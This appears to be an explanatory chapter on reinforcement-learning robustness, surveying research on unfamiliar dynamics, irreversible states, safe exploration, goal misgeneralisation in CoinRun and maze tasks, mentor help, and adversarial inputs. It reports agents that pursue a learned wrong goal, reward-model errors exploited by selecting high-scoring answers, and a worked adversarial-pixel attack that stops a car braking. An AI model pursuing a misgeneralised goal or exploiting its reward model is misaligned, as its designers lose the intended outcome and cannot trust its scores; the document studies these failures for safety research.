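Inference performs better on average because the test does little harm and gives a clear result. If the first skid wrecked the car, worst-case training would be better.

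Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, tested inference in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their weight, size, engine and other properties were, then held out the most unusual fifth. Their method, SPARC, trains two policies at once. An expert policy receives the car's properties and compresses them into a short code. A second policy receives only the last 50 observations and actions and learns to reproduce that code. Only the second policy drives in the test, so the test doesn't require the car's properties as input.

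The table compares SPARC with a policy trained on the same mix of cars but given only the current observation, which is in effect domain randomisation alone. Lap times are relative to the game's built-in driver, so lower is better, and a car that never finished counts as 2.

| Track, unseen cars | Cars that finished, randomisation alone | Cars that finished, SPARC | Lap time, randomisation alone | Lap time, SPARC |
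|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | 95.2% | 98.1% | 1.064 | 1.049 |
| Nürburgring | 81.9% | 89.0% | 1.175 | 1.120 |
| Catalunya Rallycross | 100% | 100% | 0.956 | 0.963 |

SPARC was clearly better on the Nürburgring, by far the longest track, but randomisation alone was enough on the short rallycross track. Although SPARC was more robust, its lap times on familiar cars were about 1% slower on average.

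A policy that was given each car's true properties, even during testing, finished with only 91% of the unseen cars at Grand Valley and 85% at Catalunya. It did worse than a policy trained with randomisation alone, probably because its network had never trained on property values that unusual. After a game update changed the physics, the same policy failed to finish with about 10% of the unseen cars, while SPARC failed with fewer than 5%. The update is a real example of dynamics that training could not have produced, though presumably a mild one.

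SPARC needs a simulator that can vary the relevant properties and provide their values during training. The unseen cars differed from the training cars in these same properties, so the results are little evidence of how SPARC would handle a kind of change that nobody thought to include. The policy also has no evidence about its car until it has driven for a moment. Grooten and colleagues did not test an agent with an exploration bonus, so we can't tell from their results which approach copes better.

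### States with no way back

A robot arm that pushes an object off a table can't get it back, however long it practises. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example of an irreversible state. SeRO and the other recovery methods don't help, because they assume that recovery is physically possible. An exploration bonus makes the failure more likely, because an empty table is novel and the bonus rewards the arm for producing it. Xie and colleagues' robots learn to detect and avoid irreversible states, and to ask for help if they enter one.

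Avoiding an irreversible state requires some warning. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Even a perfect uncertainty estimate does not help the agent choose, because it is equally high for both actions. Guaranteeing good results therefore requires assuming that mistakes can be undone, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that someone will help.

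In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that never stop exploring and are guaranteed, in any computable environment, to eventually act as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. They prove that if no course of action leads to near-perfect rewards forever, such an agent is certain to be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it loses every opportunity to be destroyed.

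The proof relies on the agent having to try everything again and again. However many times it has tried a course of action, its experience can't rule out that one more try would bring perfect rewards forever, so the guarantee requires it to keep trying. If one of the things it tries has a 1% chance of destroying it each time, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

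This theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues note that an ideal Bayesian agent may eventually decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. The count-based rule from the five-by-five grid doesn't stop exploring, because its $\log(t)$ term keeps growing. The agent eventually retries every action in any cell it keeps visiting, which is harmless in a grid without traps.

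Safe-exploration methods limit where the agent may go. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent starts with a set of states that it knows are safe. It adds a new state $s$ only if some state $s'$ that it has already certified satisfies

$$l(s')-L\,\|s-s'\|\ge h$$

where $l(s')$ is a cautious estimate of how safe $s'$ is, $h$ is the minimum acceptable level, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance. If $l(s')$ is 5, $h$ is 2 and $L$ is 3 per metre, the agent may go up to one metre further. If its designers are unsure of $L$ and double it to be careful, it may go only half a metre. The agent stays safe with high probability, but it never reaches a good region on the far side of a gap that it can't certify.

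Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, rely on a cautious policy that the designers supply. Their agent, SOOPER, may act freely while

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the harm done so far, $d$ is the limit on total harm, and $Q_c$ is the predicted further harm if the agent takes the action and the cautious policy then takes over, plus a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 10, the harm so far is 4, and discounting is negligible. If the predicted further harm is 3 and the penalty is 2, the total is 9 and the agent may proceed. In a less familiar state the penalty might be 4, which brings the total to 11, so the cautious policy takes over.

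SOOPER also uses uncertainty as a bonus, but only in rollouts generated by its own world model, where mistakes do no harm. It outperformed earlier safe-exploration methods on simulated benchmarks, and Wendl and colleagues also ran it on real hardware. Its guarantee limits the expected total harm, so individual accidents are still possible. The guarantee also requires a cautious policy that stays within this limit under every world model the agent considers plausible at the start.

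Too much caution can leave the agent stuck with a mediocre policy. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this with a separate exploration policy that uses optimistic estimates of both the reward and the harm of uncertain actions. The agent finds better rewards by taking risks that SOOPER would avoid.

Plaut and colleagues instead study an agent that has no prior knowledge but can ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar states. They prove that even when some mistakes are irreparable, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's performance and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero. This can take a very long time. If a state is described by $n$ numbers, the bound on the average shortfall after $T$ steps shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when $n$ is 1, and about four million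 times as many when $n$ is 10.

### The wrong goal, pursued well

An agent can also know its surroundings thoroughly and act skilfully but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the PPO agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

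The agent's value estimates did not indicate a problem. They were high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, and a coin made no discernible difference to them anywhere. Agents trained with different random seeds also behaved alike, so an ensemble of them would probably have agreed on running right.

Exploration in the training levels would not have helped, as the rewards under the two possible goals show.

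| Situation | Reward if the goal is the coin | Reward if the goal is the end of the level | Can it occur in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partway through, no coin | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| At the end, with the coin | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Partway through, at a coin | 10 | 0 | No |
| At the end, coin elsewhere | 0 | 10 | No |

An agent could visit every state in these levels and never find one where the two goals give different rewards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same best policies throughout training, training may produce a highly capable agent with either goal.

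Adding levels that separate the goals helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough to make the agents go for the coin wherever it was.

Later work found that a small share of such levels isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With levels drawn at random, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and only one level in a thousand has the cheese elsewhere, going to the corner lowers the average reward by at most 0.001, so the training signal to correct it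 is weak.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train more often on levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. For a mouse that ignores the cheese, regret is highest on levels where the cheese has moved, so it trains more on those. When given the exact regret, their most flexible method taught the right goal even when only one level in 100,000 called for different behavior under the right and wrong goals. When regret was estimated from experience, the same method did worse than training on random levels in a more complex game with keys and chests.

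Exploration could help by leading an agent to rare states where the intended goal and the learned goal call for different actions, but only if the reward in those states is correct. Suppose a programmer had rewarded CoinRun agents for touching the far wall because that was easier to detect than collecting the coin. Exploring levels with the coin away from the wall would then have reinforced the wrong goal.

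### Exposing the ambiguity

One response is to look for different explanations of the same rewards. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) did this in *CoinRun* with ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. ACE explored 50 levels with misplaced coins, without receiving any rewards. It compared its observations with its training data and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. A person could then choose between the goals by looking at one picture for each.

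| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple script that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

Exploration helped here because the new levels contained situations that distinguished between the goals, and the person supplied the missing information about the reward. Even so, the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The method also needs access to the new environment before the agent has to perform in it.

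An agent can instead ask for help during the task. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents hand control to an expert whenever they were uncertain. This raised their scores, but agents that judged uncertainty by their action probabilities mostly asked for help at the far wall, after they had missed the coin. Asking at random worked better, and asking when an observation was unusual worked about as well as asking at random.

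Trinh and colleagues also trained a helper on the test levels to decide when to request help. Given the screen image, it requested help 11.4% of the time when a coin was in view and never when one wasn't. Given only the agent's internal features, it requested help mostly near ledges, regardless of the coin. The agent's network had apparently not learned to represent the coin, so no uncertainty estimate built on its features could have flagged a misplaced coin.

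The problem of when to ask remained unsolved in a larger comparison. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) tested 23 methods in 19 environments and penalized the agent for each step under expert control. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. In 10 of the environments, a policy trained with access to the test conditions did much better, so asking at better moments could help agents a lot.

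### Inputs chosen by an adversary

If an agent is badly wrong in one state in a million, it will rarely fail by chance, but an adversary that finds this state can make the agent fail every time.

Small changes to many inputs can create such a state. Suppose a car decides whether to brake by adding up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and brakes if the total is above zero. For a picture of a pedestrian, the total is 4. Random changes of 0.05 to each pixel mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.05. An adversary who chooses the direction of each change can lower the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5, to −1, so the car doesn't brake. An agent that explores its training environments won't come across this picture, because no sequence of its actions produces it.

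An ensemble may also fail to signal uncertainty if its members have learned similar weights. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found a comparable weakness in reward models, which score the answers of language models. When researchers generated many answers and picked the one that a reward model scored highest, other reward models that had started from the same pretrained network also overrated it. Their agreement was misleading because they shared errors, and selecting for high scores exploited those errors without anyone acting maliciously.

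An adversary that knows how the agent measures uncertainty can also look for inputs where the agent is confident but wrong. Testing the uncertainty estimate on ordinary data doesn't rule out such inputs, because they may be too rare to appear in the test.

Designers can use an adversary in training, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did when they searched for levels with high regret. How much this helps depends on what the adversary can change. When none of the original levels distinguished the goal of reaching the cheese from that of reaching the corner, their method prevented the wrong goal only if the adversary could edit levels to move the cheese away from the corner. A real attacker may be able to change things that the training adversary could not, such as the markings on a road.
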